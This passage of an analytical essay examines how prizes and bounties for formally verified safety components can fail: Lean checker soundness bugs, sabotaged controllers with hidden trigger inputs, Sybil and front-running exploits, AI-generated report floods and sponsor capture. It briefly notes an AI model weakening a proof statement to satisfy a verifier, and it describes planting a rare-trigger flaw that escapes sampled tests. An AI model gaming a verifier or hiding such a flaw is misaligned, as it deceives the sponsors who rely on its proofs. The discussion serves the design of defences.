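Formal proof removes one large source of false claims. Feng and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini-based system to work through 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and human experts reviewed the promising answers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions that reviewers graded were "meaningfully correct", and suggests that requiring a complete Lean proof would prevent such errors. It would rule out faulty reasoning, but a contributor who misread the question could still give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

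*Formal Conjectures* checks each new definition by proving small facts that should follow from it. These tests and supporting facts make up 36% of the collection. Before offering any money, a sponsor of safety components could similarly prove that its specification accepts the warehouse cart runs that everybody agrees are acceptable and rejects those that everybody agrees are unacceptable.

They also have AI systems regularly try to prove and disprove every statement. When one succeeds, it is usually because the problem was stated incorrectly. Testing both directions matters because a misstated problem can be trivially false as well as trivially true. Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems lets a model solve a problem by proving either the conjecture or its negation. A sponsor could run a strong AI system on its specification overnight. If a one-line program meets a requirement that the sponsor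 expected to take months, the sponsor should check the requirement for mistakes.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Lean's kernel, which does the final check on each proof, accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Ramana Kumar had published the disproof, which was produced with help from an AI system. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, also accepted the disproof.

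Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recounts the bug's history in a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to inspect one part of certain unusual definitions, so a submission could hide an invalid step there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the error could have made the kernel accept any theorem at all.

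The second checker's failure was more surprising, because it had inspected the part that the kernel missed. It had an unrelated error, which Bailey's project had fixed a week earlier, and the disproof happened to need both errors. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the second checker's error. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's error because it reused that part of the kernel's design.

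Lean's developers had repaired a different kernel error six days earlier (Lean, 2026), which somebody had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September they fixed three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models. According to the release notes, these three need a deliberately constructed input. They therefore matter a great deal to a sponsor who accepts proofs from strangers, though hardly at all to a mathematician checking their own work. One of the three also got past nanoda, though the developers believe that lean4lean would have caught it.

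Errors can also arise outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof of a few lines that Lean appeared to accept. The kernel worked properly, but a library function for extracting part of a text didn't match its mathematical description when it ran. Lean's developers have fixed that too.

Sponsors should still use proof checkers, which are far more reliable than human referees on long technical arguments. But a sponsor should run at least two, written by different people, and keep both up to date. Lean now has a public site where anyone can submit a checker, and any disagreement between checkers points to an error in at least one of them. The sponsor should also keep every proof it has paid for and recheck them all after each repair to a checker. Rechecking costs little, and it gives the sponsor a reason to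 hold back part of the money for a while.

### Error, opportunism and sabotage

The contributor whose submission returns 0 for every list might have done this for any of three reasons. An *error* is a flaw the contributor doesn't know about. *Opportunism* is taking an easier route to the money while knowing, or at least suspecting, that the sponsor wants something else. *Sabotage* is putting in a flaw because the contributor wants the component to fail or do harm.

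A sponsor usually can't tell from the submission whether a flaw is deliberate, and AI systems make this harder. The person who submits a proof may believe it shows what the sponsor asked for, while the model that wrote it weakened the statement because that was the quickest way to satisfy the verifier. Motive matters when the sponsor decides whether to work with someone again, but it shouldn't affect whether the submission passes.

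Sabotage is the hardest of the three to prevent, because a saboteur can leave the specification alone and choose the worst program that meets it. For the warehouse cart, a saboteur could submit a controller that behaves normally unless the route planner sends one particular number out of the 4,294,967,296 that a 32-bit request can hold. That number makes the controller take the cart straight to 10 metres per second, even if the planner has requested a stop beside a loading dock. The proof is still valid because the cart never exceeds the limit.

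Hidden tests would almost certainly miss this. A million random requests would have about a 0.02% chance of including the right number, and would take 28 hours to run on a real cart that handles ten a second. An accidental error might be just as hard to find, but it is more likely to affect a whole range of requests, because the programmer didn't design it to be rare.

The sponsor can remove the opportunity by requiring that the command never exceed the request. The saboteur could then only make the cart slower than it should be, which is still a problem if it stops in a fire exit. The strictest option is to require the component to give exactly the same command as a simple reference program for every speed and request. The contributor can then make the component faster or smaller, but can't choose which commands it gives. This only works when the sponsor can write a reference program, which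 is feasible for a speed limiter but not for a chatbot. Even then, the sponsor has to cut the component off from the network.

Defences that cover every case work equally well whichever of the three motives a contributor has. If somebody other than the prover sets the specification, neither a careless contributor nor a hostile one can replace it with something easier. For example, when OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, its formal proof used the existing statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection with only technical changes, so readers didn't have to trust OpenAI's own version of the problem. This protection fails if the person who writes the specification is secretly working with the contributor, because that person could leave a gap on purpose.

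Reachability checks and tests of implication also work the same way whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate, because contradictory assumptions contradict each other regardless of what the contributor intended. Intent matters only slightly more for independent checkers. They are excellent against honest errors, since two separately written programs seldom fail on the same proof by accident. They also make sabotage harder, because the attacker needs a single submission that gets past every checker. The Collatz disproof shows that this can happen, apparently without anybody intending it.

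Hidden tests and human review check only a sample of the possible cases. They work well against errors, and against opportunism as long as contributors can't predict what the tests or reviewers will check. A saboteur can put the flaw where neither is likely to find it. Review is also unreliable when there is too much to read.

Sponsors still need human reviewers, because the other defences rely on the specification describing what people want. The reviewers should focus on the specification, the assumptions and the description of the environment, and leave the proof to the checkers. For the speed limiter, this material is about a page long. Ideally, at least one reviewer would be a warehouse worker who knows where the ramps are.

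## Exploiting the payment rule

A contributor whose submission is sound can still cheat by collecting more money for it than the sponsor meant to pay, for example by getting paid for it more than once.

### One contributor, several names

In Certora's Blockswap contest, the value of a bug fell by a tenth for each finder after the first, and the finders split the remainder equally. Code4rena says the reduction is meant to prevent *Sybil attacks*, in which one contributor poses as several to collect more than one share.

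If a bug is worth X to a single finder, n finders receive X × 0.9^(n−1) between them. A contributor who uses k identities beside m other finders holds k of the m + k shares, and collects

X × k/(m + k) × 0.9^(m + k − 1)

For a bug worth $1,000, this gives:

| Identities used | No other finder | One other | Two others | Four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $450 | $270 | $131 |
| 2 | $900 | $540 | $365 | $197 |
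| 3 | $810 | $547 | $394 | $228 |
| 4 | $729 | $525 | $394 | $239 |
| 5 | $656 | $492 | $380 | $239 |

The rule deters a sole finder from using a second identity, which would cost them $100. If one other person finds the bug, a second identity raises the contributor's take from $450 to $540, and a third raises it to about $547. The honest finder's share drops from $450 to $270, and then to $182. The incentive to add identities is greatest for easy bugs that many people find. With four other finders, a contributor using four identities collects 82% more than they would with one.

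A steeper reduction would prevent this. If the value halved with each extra finder, a second identity would never be profitable, however many other finders there were. But two honest finders would then get $250 each instead of $450, and five would get $12.50 each instead of $131.

These figures assume a fixed payment per point, but the contest paid out its whole pool however many points were awarded. Suppose two equally valuable bugs have one finder each, so each finder gets half of the $10,500 for injected bugs. If one of them claims under two names, their points fall from 1 to 0.9 and the total falls from 2 to 1.9. Their share drops from 50% to 47.4%, so they lose $276 instead of the $525 they would lose with a fixed payment per point. If everybody catches the same bugs, the penalty has no effect, because it reduces every score equally. Two contributors who each catch everything get $5,250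 each, but if one of them adds a second identity, that contributor gets $7,000.

The $3,000 for participation had no reduction. Ten eligible contributors would each receive $300, but if one of them used five identities, that person would collect $1,071. Judges who read every entry would probably notice five copies of one specification, but a language model can reword a specification in minutes, which could make the copies harder to detect.

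Paying more for the first few items creates the same problem. Under Certora's 2022 plan, a person with twelve good rules would have earned $6,500, but four people with three rules each would have earned $8,000.

The usual remedy is to check identities, such as by asking for a passport before paying, but this makes a prize less open. Stenberg, who founded curl, a widely used program for transferring data, writes that most vulnerability reports to the project come from people who have never sent one before, and that many use pseudonyms. Some of them would presumably give up if they had to prove who they were. Identity checks also don't stop three friends from sharing one specification and registering separately, which earns them as much as three false names would.

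A sponsor that needs only one copy of a result can avoid the problem by paying only for the first accepted submission, as in the Rust contest. The same proof submitted under ten names then earns one payment. However, this rule gives contributors a stronger reason to steal one another's work and submit it first.

### Copying a rival's entry

Private working copies, like those in the Blockswap contest, are enough protection for contributors who trust the organisers. A prize that pays automatically through a blockchain is more exposed, because other people can see a submission before it takes effect. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) describes how an attacker can then *front-run* the submission, for instance by paying a higher fee to have their own claim processed first.

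*Commit-then-reveal* submission, the hash-first method described earlier for automatic prizes, prevents simple copying. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file but nobody can turn back into the file. A secure version of the method has three steps:

1. The contributor computes the hash of the submission together with their name and a long random number, and publishes only the hash.
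2. Once the hash is on record, the contributor publishes the submission, the name and the random number before a deadline.
3. The sponsor recomputes the hash to confirm that it matches, and pays for the earliest one whose submission passes the acceptance test.

A rival who copies the submission at the second step is too late to have the earliest hash. Including the name stops the rival from republishing somebody else's hash as their own. The random number matters when the submission is short. Without it, if a flaw in the cart's controller depends on one 32-bit request, a rival could hash every possible request to find the match.

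The hash protects contributors from rivals but not from the sponsor. If the contribution is a proof of a fixed statement, anyone can verify it with a public checker and expose a sponsor who refuses to pay. Contributors who report flaws are harder to protect, because the sponsor learns what it needs from reading the report and can then call the flaw minor. *VeriOSS* (Canidio, Costa and Galletta, 2021) proposes disclosing a bug in stages, with a payment at each stage.

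One VeriOSS example is a small piece of C code that takes a number from 0 to 255, adds 1, divides 255 by the result and rounds down, then divides 1 by that. It fails only for the input 255, because 255/256 rounds down to 0 and the code then divides by zero. Under VeriOSS, the sponsor first states formally which failures qualify. The finder publishes hashes of the program's successive states, so they can't be changed later, and reveals only that the last divisor was 0. From the code, the sponsor works out that the number before it must have been above 255. The sponsor then locks the first payment in a smart contract that accepts any number meeting this condition and matching the hash. The finder reveals 256 and collects the payment, and they repeat the process back to the input.

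The example also shows how a sponsor could cheat. Once the sponsor knows the number was 256, it can work out the input and has no reason to fund another stage. Canidio and colleagues answer that each payment must match the value of what the finder reveals, or that a second contract could hold all the payments until the finder has disclosed everything. VeriOSS was a design on paper, and they acknowledge other difficulties. The conditions can grow exponentially as a stage covers more steps of the program. Everything the finder reveals is public immediately, so an attacker may use the bug before anyone fixes it.

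Staged disclosure suits a bug that results from a long chain of events. It wouldn't help somebody who notices that a specification for the warehouse cart omits ramps, because mentioning ramps reveals the whole finding.

### Keeping a finding back or selling it

A contributor may also delay a submission in the hope of a higher reward. For example, OpenAI doubled its reward for biological jailbreaks. Anyone who already had one and was eligible for both rewards would have gained by waiting, provided nobody else reported it first. If the reward is certain to double, waiting earns more on average whenever the chance of someone else reporting first is below 50%. Similarly, a sponsor that raises its offer for every unclaimed proof challenge gives people a reason to withhold finished proofs.

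Other buyers may pay more than the sponsor for a vulnerability, and few sponsors can outbid the highest-paying ones. Breidenbach and colleagues reported in 2018 that serious vulnerabilities could sell on the grey market for ten to a hundred times the bounty. At the time, Apple paid at most $200,000, while a broker reportedly offered $1.5 million for certain ways of breaking into an iPhone.

Breidenbach and colleagues try to make a typical bug less useful to a thief. In their *Hydra* design, several teams write separate versions of the same smart contract, called heads, and all of them run on every input. If the outputs agree, the contract continues. If they differ, it stops, pays a bounty to whoever sent the input, and moves the funds to safety. A thief therefore has to find an input that makes every head give the same wrong answer.

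Somebody who has found a bug in one head can take the bounty now or keep looking for a way to fool all the heads. Other people are searching too, and if one of them claims the bounty first, the bug becomes worthless. With some simplifying assumptions about how people find bugs, the chance of succeeding in time is 1/(α × gap + 1). Here α is the speed at which honest searchers find bugs divided by the attacker's speed, and the gap is how many times likelier an input is to break at least one head than to defeat them all. Reporting the bug pays better on average if

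bounty > balance/(α × gap + 1)

Suppose the contract holds $1 million, and the attacker is as fast as all the honest searchers combined. With a gap of 100, any bounty above $9,901 is enough to make claiming it the attacker's better choice. If the attacker is ten times as fast, the bounty has to exceed $90,909. With an ordinary bounty, an attacker who can already empty the contract would do better by claiming the bounty only if it exceeded $1 million. The same is true under Hydra, but Hydra makes such discoveries much rarer.

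Hydra depends mainly on its heads, which are separately written programs, seldom failing in the same way. Experiments since the 1980s have shown that such programs share more mistakes than chance would predict. Breidenbach and colleagues reanalysed one such experiment at NASA and found that three programs failed together at least 75 times less often than a single program failed. With a gap of 75, a $1 million contract facing an equally fast attacker needs a bounty above $13,158. They also judge that Hydra would probably have prevented six of nine well-known smart contract failures. It would have helped only partly with the two largest, which affected $300 million and $180 million.

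For a safety component, the specification is the weak point. If three teams build a speed limiter from a specification that omits ramps, their controllers will all let the cart go too fast on a ramp, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Controllers written by the same language model may share other mistakes as well. The specification must also determine every output exactly, or the system will stop and pay a bounty because one controller brakes more gently than another. Stopping must also be safe, as it usually is for a contract or a warehouse cart but not for an aircraft.

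The calculation also depends on the attacker risking the loss of the bounty, which commit-then-reveal doesn't guarantee on a blockchain. An attacker who already knows the bug can wait until somebody else sends a hash to the bounty contract, then front-run it with their own hash, without needing to read the submission. They lose nothing by waiting, so the bounty would again have to exceed the whole balance.

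Breidenbach and colleagues solve this with a *submarine commitment*, which disguises the first step as an ordinary payment to a new address. The contributor later reveals a key showing that the address was derived from the bounty contract and their own account. By then the attacker can no longer insert an earlier claim, and can win only by having already posted claims continuously, each requiring a deposit. For a $100,000 bounty and a week of competition, they calculate that a deposit of $278 makes this strategy unprofitable. In an ordinary contest, the sponsor could keep the list of hashes secret until the deadline, if contributors trust it to do so.

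### Planting a flaw

If a sponsor pays both for components and for reports of flaws in them, a contributor can try to earn both payments. Suppose an engineer receives $5,000 for a specification of the warehouse cart and deliberately leaves out the ramps, an omission that a proof checker wouldn't detect. A friend then reports the omission and claims a $10,000 bounty.

Contests that always pay out the whole pool make planting bugs more attractive. In the Blockswap contest, if only one real bug had been found, of medium severity and by one person, that person would have received the entire $16,500 set aside for real bugs. A developer could have planted such a bug and told a friend where to look. There seems to be no published case of this in a verification contest, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a planted bug looks just like an honest mistake. Deposits and limits on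 the reward for finding bugs can make planting them unprofitable.

### Flooding the judges

Submissions can do damage even when they fool no one, because someone has to read them. Language models let people write plausible reports with almost no effort, and bug bounty programs have struggled to keep up since 2025.

The best-documented case is curl, which has perhaps 30 billion installations. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would stop paying for vulnerability reports on 31 January. Stenberg writes that the bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. More than 15% of reports were real in earlier years, but below 5% were in 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, the project also received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, and each took longer to judge. If a report takes two hours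 to judge, the maintainers spend about 13 hours for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 40 hours when 5% are.

Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the cause, although other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, hadn't seen a similar rise. Reports fell substantially once the bounty ended, but curl had moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which may also have contributed. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Within months it was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

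These reports were much better than the earlier ones, but they gave the maintainers no less work. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Since 26 October, they have required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where others can help assess them. Stenberg says that over 90% of submissions in the last few years were below high severity.

Maintainers still have to judge what an AI scanner reports. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 findings from one scanner, of which the project confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But an Anthropic employee used the company's scanner to find curl's first high-severity flaw in nearly three years, and curl paid nothing for the report. A project that stopped reading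 AI-assisted reports would miss discoveries like that.

Larger sponsors have also cut back:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions on 27 March. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that it had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. HackerOne, which runs the fund, said that AI was making flaws easier to find and that this balance needed to change. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* announced that the project, which makes software for running JavaScript, had lost its bounty as a result.
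- Intel appears to have suspended a programme that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*. The company gave no reason, so AI may not be to blame.
- Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme on 1 October. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes the company as blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google had already warned of a surge in March, as Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, points out. It has promised an update in early 2027, and until then suggests its other programmes, including one that rewards patches.

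A sponsor could charge for each submission and refund the fee if the report is valid. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a careless report costs nothing to produce. With a 5% chance of success, the report is worth $50 on average. With a $60 fee, its sender would lose $7 on average, while someone with a 15% chance would still make $99. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people with real findings. He prefers limits on how often people can report and how new their accounts can be. Node.js now requires a minimum "signal", HackerOne's measure of a reporter's record. Both approaches are less intrusive than a passport check, but they still make it harder for newcomers to report a finding.

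### What a proof checker can reject

A sponsor that pays for proofs against a fixed specification can handle invalid submissions more easily than curl can, because a program checks them. If 10,000 people submit invalid proofs and each costs $1 to check, the sponsor spends $10,000. Reading 10,000 written reports at two hours each would take 20,000 hours. The sponsor does need to limit how long the checker runs on each proof, because otherwise a few very large proofs could block the queue.

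Automated checking saves less review time when contributors also write the specifications. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a specification, some code and a proof, and the checker rejects 600 submissions. Reviewers still have to read the other 400 specifications, which takes 200 hours at half an hour each, although reachability checks and injected bugs can rule out some of them first.

Bounties for gaps in a specification could produce many claims that are true but unimportant, like the 36 ordinary bugs in curl. An AI system could generate thousands of faulty token contracts that pass the existing rules, each exposing a real gap. One might fail only when a particular customer transfers exactly seven tokens. Whenever the sponsor accepts a new rule, it can rerun all the waiting claims and reject those the rule catches, but somebody still has to judge the first claim of each kind. Certora limited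 its costs by paying for only the first five missing rules.

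## Who decides what is rewarded

*Capture* is control of a prize's targets, rules or judging by a party that gains from the outcome. It can make a prize fail its purpose even if every contributor is honest and every submission obeys the rules, because the rules themselves serve that party's interest. Contributors who cheat, by contrast, get bad submissions past the rules or collect more than the sponsor meant to pay.

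Suppose a company that makes warehouse carts sponsors a prize for safety components. It could reward keeping to speed limits, which its carts already do, and offer nothing for detecting obstacles, which they do badly. It could word the success criteria so that contributors may assume a flat floor. It could approve only the verifier it sells. It could also have its own engineers judge the entries, and they could be stricter with a rival's.

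The two best-documented contests divide these four kinds of control differently:

| | Rust contest | Certora's Blockswap contest |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anyone may propose one, and a committee approves it | The code of one service, Blockswap |
| Success criteria | The proposer drafts them, and the committee approves them | Certora writes the injected bugs and rates the real ones |
| Approved tools | Anyone may apply to add one | Certora's verifier only |
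| Judging | At least two committee members | Certora |

A conflict of interest isn't evidence that anybody has misbehaved. It does show which decisions contributors have to take on trust.

### AWS and the Rust contest

AWS pays for the Rust contest and builds Kani, the tool most contributors use. The host is the Rust Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Rust language. When it announced the contest, the foundation disclosed that AWS is one of its Platinum Members and said it was hosting purely because it believes in safe libraries and wants insight into such important work. The disclosure helps, but the foundation still has a reason to stay on good terms with AWS.

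Le Blanc and Lam report that Amazon staff had proposed almost all of the 27 challenges by October 2025, and that at least two had come from elsewhere. They found that outside groups could propose challenges but were keener to contribute tools. This makes sense, because a research group gains users and publicity when the committee approves its verifier, whereas a new challenge mostly creates work for other people.

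Cook and colleagues say the first plan relied almost exclusively on one tool, Kani, but the contest now accepts three others and is reviewing four more. *General Rules*, which looks like an earlier draft of the rules, gave decisions about tools to an "independent committee" of Rust open-source developers and AWS. The current handbook, *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, refers only to "the committee". The draft also let a tool keep its approval if a library update stopped it working, whereas now a tool can lose approval if nobody fixes it promptly. This change is sensible, since a broken tool can't check anything, but it favours tools with full-time staff.

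ESBMC is one of the outside tools, and its developers won a cash prize for adding it to the contest. In the Rust Foundation's *Expanding the Rust Formal Verification Ecosystem*, team member Rafael Menezes praises AWS staff for setting up meetings to give technical advice. He also says ESBMC relies on Kani to translate Rust programs correctly. If Kani mistranslated a function, both tools could approve the same wrong result, so they aren't fully independent checks.

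Contributors used Kani, the sponsor's tool, for six of the nine challenges solved by October 2025. Le Blanc and Lam attribute its popularity to convenience. Kani may also keep an advantage after the contest ends, because it and ESBMC can directly read the experimental contracts that Rust's language team has accepted, while VeriFast and Flux need extra annotations.

The judging depends heavily on Amazon. AWS's *Verify the Safety of the Rust Standard Library* describes a technical review committee, which anyone can join by submitting a change that adds their name. At least two members must approve every change, so the existing members presumably decide who joins. Le Blanc and Lam report that the committee consists mainly of Amazon staff, with a few invited members from universities and other companies. The approval rule allows both reviewers to have the same employer.

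AWS and the Rust Foundation both describe a separate rewards committee, but their announcements don't name its members. Le Blanc and Lam say the committee, made up mainly of people from Amazon, sets the amounts. Some contributors have had to start work without knowing the reward. While the first challenge was open, the handbook listed its reward as "N/A". Le Blanc and Lam, who solved it, list the reward as $10,000.

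The strongest protection against capture is that the work is public. Anyone can read the proofs, the contracts and the discussion of each submission, which is how Le Blanc and Lam could study the contest. Rust's library team provides a second but limited check. The Rust Project's *Survey tools suitability for Std safety verification* asks the team for "moral support", and for ordinary reviews when somebody wants to move contracts from the contest's copy into Rust itself. The contributor may already have collected the reward by then.

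AWS has less to gain from paying for a bad contract than from impressive figures about its own tools. RustConf (2026), a conference for Rust programmers, scheduled Michael Tautschnig, an AWS scientist and a lead developer of Kani, to announce the latest winners in September. The listing promoted "over 11,000 functions now machine-proved free of key memory-safety violations". Most of these results come from AWS's Autoharness, and only 989 functions have proofs against a contract. AWS wasn't hiding the difference, which Tautschnig explained clearly in an August article for the Rust Foundation, but people who read only the conference listing would see just the larger number.

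### Certora as toolmaker and judge

Contributors to the Blockswap contest needed a key from Certora to use its verifier. Code4rena's published terms required even a report of a real bug to include a rule that detected it, so someone who found a serious flaw by another method couldn't collect from this pool without learning Certora's language.

Putting one firm in charge has advantages. Certora knows its verifier better than anyone, and automatic scoring leaves little room to favour particular contributors, because a rule either catches a bug or doesn't. But automatic scoring doesn't prevent a bias that affects every entry equally. If the verifier handles some kind of fault badly, Certora has little reason to inject such faults, and the scores will make the specifications look more complete than they are.

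Certora's judges had access to contributors' private work during the contest, and the company released the hidden bugs only after the deadline. Contributors had to trust that it hadn't chosen those bugs after reading their rules. An organiser could prove that it had chosen the bugs beforehand by publishing a hash of them on the first day, just as a contributor to an automatic prize can commit to a proof before revealing it.

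The Blockswap rules didn't describe a way to appeal, but Certora's 2025 contests let contributors correct provisional results. Certora has since made its verifier open source, so people can now test a rule without the company's permission.

### John Harrison and the Board of Longitude

A famous dispute over who decides a prize began in 1714, when the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025), which reviews a history of the Board of Longitude, puts the top prize at more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman. Parliament provided for up to 23 commissioners, later known as the Board, to assess proposals. The law required a method that was "Practicable and Useful at Sea", but the test was a single voyage to the West Indies.

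The commissioners first met as a group in 1737, solely to discuss a clock by John Harrison. Oxford University Press' *The historian and the longitude* (2017) recounts that they granted him £500, five times the Astronomer Royal's annual salary, to build a second one. By 1760 his grants had reached £4,000, and he had spent 19 years on his third timekeeper. He then asked the commissioners to test a fourth, which resembled a large watch. After a voyage that ended in 1764, everybody agreed that it was accurate enough for the full £20,000.

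The Board wasn't sure that Harrison had solved the problem. The watch might have succeeded by chance, or because Harrison was exceptionally talented. The Board wanted to know whether moderately competent makers could produce others in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. It offered to pay Harrison half the money once he explained how the watch worked, and the other half once somebody proved that such watches could be produced routinely. Harrison explained the watch and received £10,000, then appealed to Parliament and the King for the rest.

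Harrison had a good case, because he had passed the test laid down in the law and the Board spelled out the production requirement only afterwards. The Board may also have had a conflict of interest. It came to oversee the *Nautical Almanac*, which published the calculations needed for the main rival to a timekeeper, a method based on the Moon's distance from certain stars.

The Board had a good case too. The words "practicable and useful" had been in the law since 1714, and a device that only one man could make would have been little use to most ships. The Board also had reason to be cautious, since many schemes of the period failed or were fraudulent. Harrison's watch never went into regular production, and the successful chronometers of the late eighteenth century had a quite different design. In *Law and Longitude*, Siegel (2009) considers how a court might rule on the dispute and suggests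 that the Board interpreted the law reasonably and wasn't improperly biased against Harrison's method.

The Board was probably right to doubt that the watch was a practical solution, but the way it decided looked unfair. The same people interpreted an ambiguous requirement after seeing the entry and then judged whether the entry met it. Popular accounts still treat Harrison as the victim.

### Certificates for what a product already does

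An AI developer that sponsors a safety prize could bias the results by choosing which properties to reward, even if every entry is judged correctly. Suppose outside experts list 40 safety properties that matter for an AI agent, and the developer's product already has ten of them. The developer offers prizes for proofs of those ten, and contributors deliver ten valid proofs. It then advertises that independent researchers have verified every safety property in its programme, although the programme left out the other 30.

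If an outside body had drawn ten of the 40 properties at random, the product would have had 2.5 of them on average. The chance that it had all ten would have been about one in 850 million. The proofs are still useful, especially if the developer repeats them for each new version, but a buyer learns nothing from them about the other 30 properties. If buyers or regulators treated the developer's ten as a standard, a rival with different strengths would also be at a disadvantage.

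Developers can reply that they know best which components matter, and they are largely right. They can read the source code and the incident reports, while an outside panel might spend its money on properties that make little practical difference. The Rust contest would have had few challenges without Amazon's staff.

The first Rust challenge shows how useful inside knowledge can be. Its proposers traced which functions in the core library eventually use a risky operation that reinterprets data as a different type. They listed 47 targets and explained which groups they had left out and why. However, contributors had to complete only 35 targets, so they could skip the 12 hardest.

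A developer that knows where its product is weakest also knows which targets to avoid. This knowledge is a good reason to let it nominate targets, but not to let it make the final choice alone. It could also publish the candidate targets it rejected. Anthropic has done something similar by publishing specifications that Claude failed to prove.

### Dividing up control

When an AI developer sponsors a prize, the most valuable change would be to have someone else choose at least some of the targets, because honest judging can't make up for a list that leaves out the important properties.

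Having one body set targets and another judge entries would also stop judges from reinterpreting a target to suit an entry they like. Finding enough experts would be difficult, though. Bart Jacobs, the VeriFast developer who solved two of the Rust challenges, also co-wrote Cook and colleagues' paper about the results. Excluding everyone with such a connection would leave few people who understand the proofs.

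A milder rule would require at least one approval from outside the sponsor. Suppose eight of a committee's twelve members work for the sponsor. If two reviewers are chosen at random, both will be sponsor employees 42% of the time. The rule would prevent this, but with 450 submissions, the four outsiders would have to review about 112 each. The sponsor might need to pay them for the work.

Pooled funding makes a prize less dependent on one company. If five sponsors contribute equally and one leaves in protest at a decision, the prize loses only 20% of its money. AWS and the trading firm Jane Street fund the prizes at the VerifyThis contest, but the organisers award them, according to VerifyThis' *Latest Awards* (2026). A pool of five AI developers could still favour easy targets, since all five would benefit. A better pool would include money from buyers, insurers, charities or governments,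 who want to know which properties a product lacks.

Publishing reasons takes little effort, and the sponsor should do it for rejected targets as well as rejected submissions. The Board of Longitude kept careful minutes, and historians have used its archive to reassess its decisions. Contributors need the reasons much sooner, while they can still challenge them.

Appeals help a contributor whose work the judges have misread, if people other than those judges hear the appeal. They are less useful when the rules are ambiguous. In an example described by Legal History Blog (2008), Siegel imagines Harrison asking a modern court to review the Board's refusal. If the court asked only whether the Board's reading of the rules was reasonable, Harrison could lose even if his own reading was also reasonable. Appeals also can't correct a bad choice of targets, because there is no rejected submission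 to appeal.

Open licences let people act on a disagreement without winning an appeal. The Rust contest requires contributors to have the right to copy, modify and redistribute their work, and its repository is public. An outside group that disliked AWS's priorities could copy the repository and offer its own rewards for other functions. For an AI product, the licence would have to cover the specification, the proof and the component, so that others could rerun the checker and confirm that the proof applies to the product on sale. A developer that wants to keep the component secret could give an independent auditor access instead, but then somebody has to decide who chooses and pays the auditor.

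## Writing the rules of the prize

The rules of a prize are a specification of what counts as success. Like any other specification, they can have gaps, even if nobody captures the prize.

Suppose the sponsor of the warehouse cart promises $20,000 for a speed limiter whose proof the checker accepts. A controller that never moves the cart would qualify. The sponsor could offer $2,000 to anyone who finds such a gap in the rules, but that offer would need its own rules about what counts as a gap, to exclude claims for things like spelling mistakes. A prize for gaps in the second set of rules would need a third set, and this could continue with no obvious end.

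### Where the regress can stop

One reply is to shrink the prize at each level, which limits the sponsor's losses but doesn't reduce the danger to people in the warehouse in the same way. If the sponsor offers $20,000, then $2,000, then $200 and so on, wrongly paying one claim at every level costs at most $22,222, however many levels there are. But if a badly worded rule leads a judge to reject a valid report that the cart goes too fast on ramps, the sponsor saves $2,000 and the fault remains.

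The questions that judges must answer can also be made simpler. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system for paying strangers to run long computations. If a challenger disputes a result, the judges don't have the computing power to repeat the whole computation, so the two sides narrow the dispute in rounds. In each round, the person who did the work publishes fingerprints of the computer's state at evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first one that looks wrong. The next round covers only the steps between that point and the one before it. With ten points per round, nine rounds narrow a billion steps to one, and the judges check only that step.

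This works because everyone agrees on what a correct step is. People who disagree about what counts as harmful advice from a chatbot can't settle their dispute by dividing it into smaller pieces. At best they can find a conversation that two specifications treat differently and ask somebody to decide.

The other reply is that the regress ends in human judgement. A judge doesn't need a rule defining uselessness to see that a stationary cart is useless. The two replies together are probably good enough for the speed limiter, because most disputes are about a single run of the cart. For the chatbot, the judge at the bottom level faces much the same question as the judge at the top, so extra levels achieve little.

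### Fixed rules and judges' discretion

If some human judgement is unavoidable, the sponsor must decide how much to allow. Fixed rules let contributors predict whether they will get paid. Suppose the prize is $20,000 and a genuine speed limiter costs $12,000 to develop. A contributor who is sure of winning makes $8,000. If the contributor thinks the judges would reject a good entry one time in five, the average profit falls to $4,000, and at two times in five it falls to zero. Contributors who suspect the judges of favouring somebody else will be the first to stay away.

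Under fixed rules, the sponsor must pay $20,000 for the cart that never moves. Judges with discretion can refuse, but if they explain the requirement only after seeing the entry, they will look as unfair as the Board of Longitude did.

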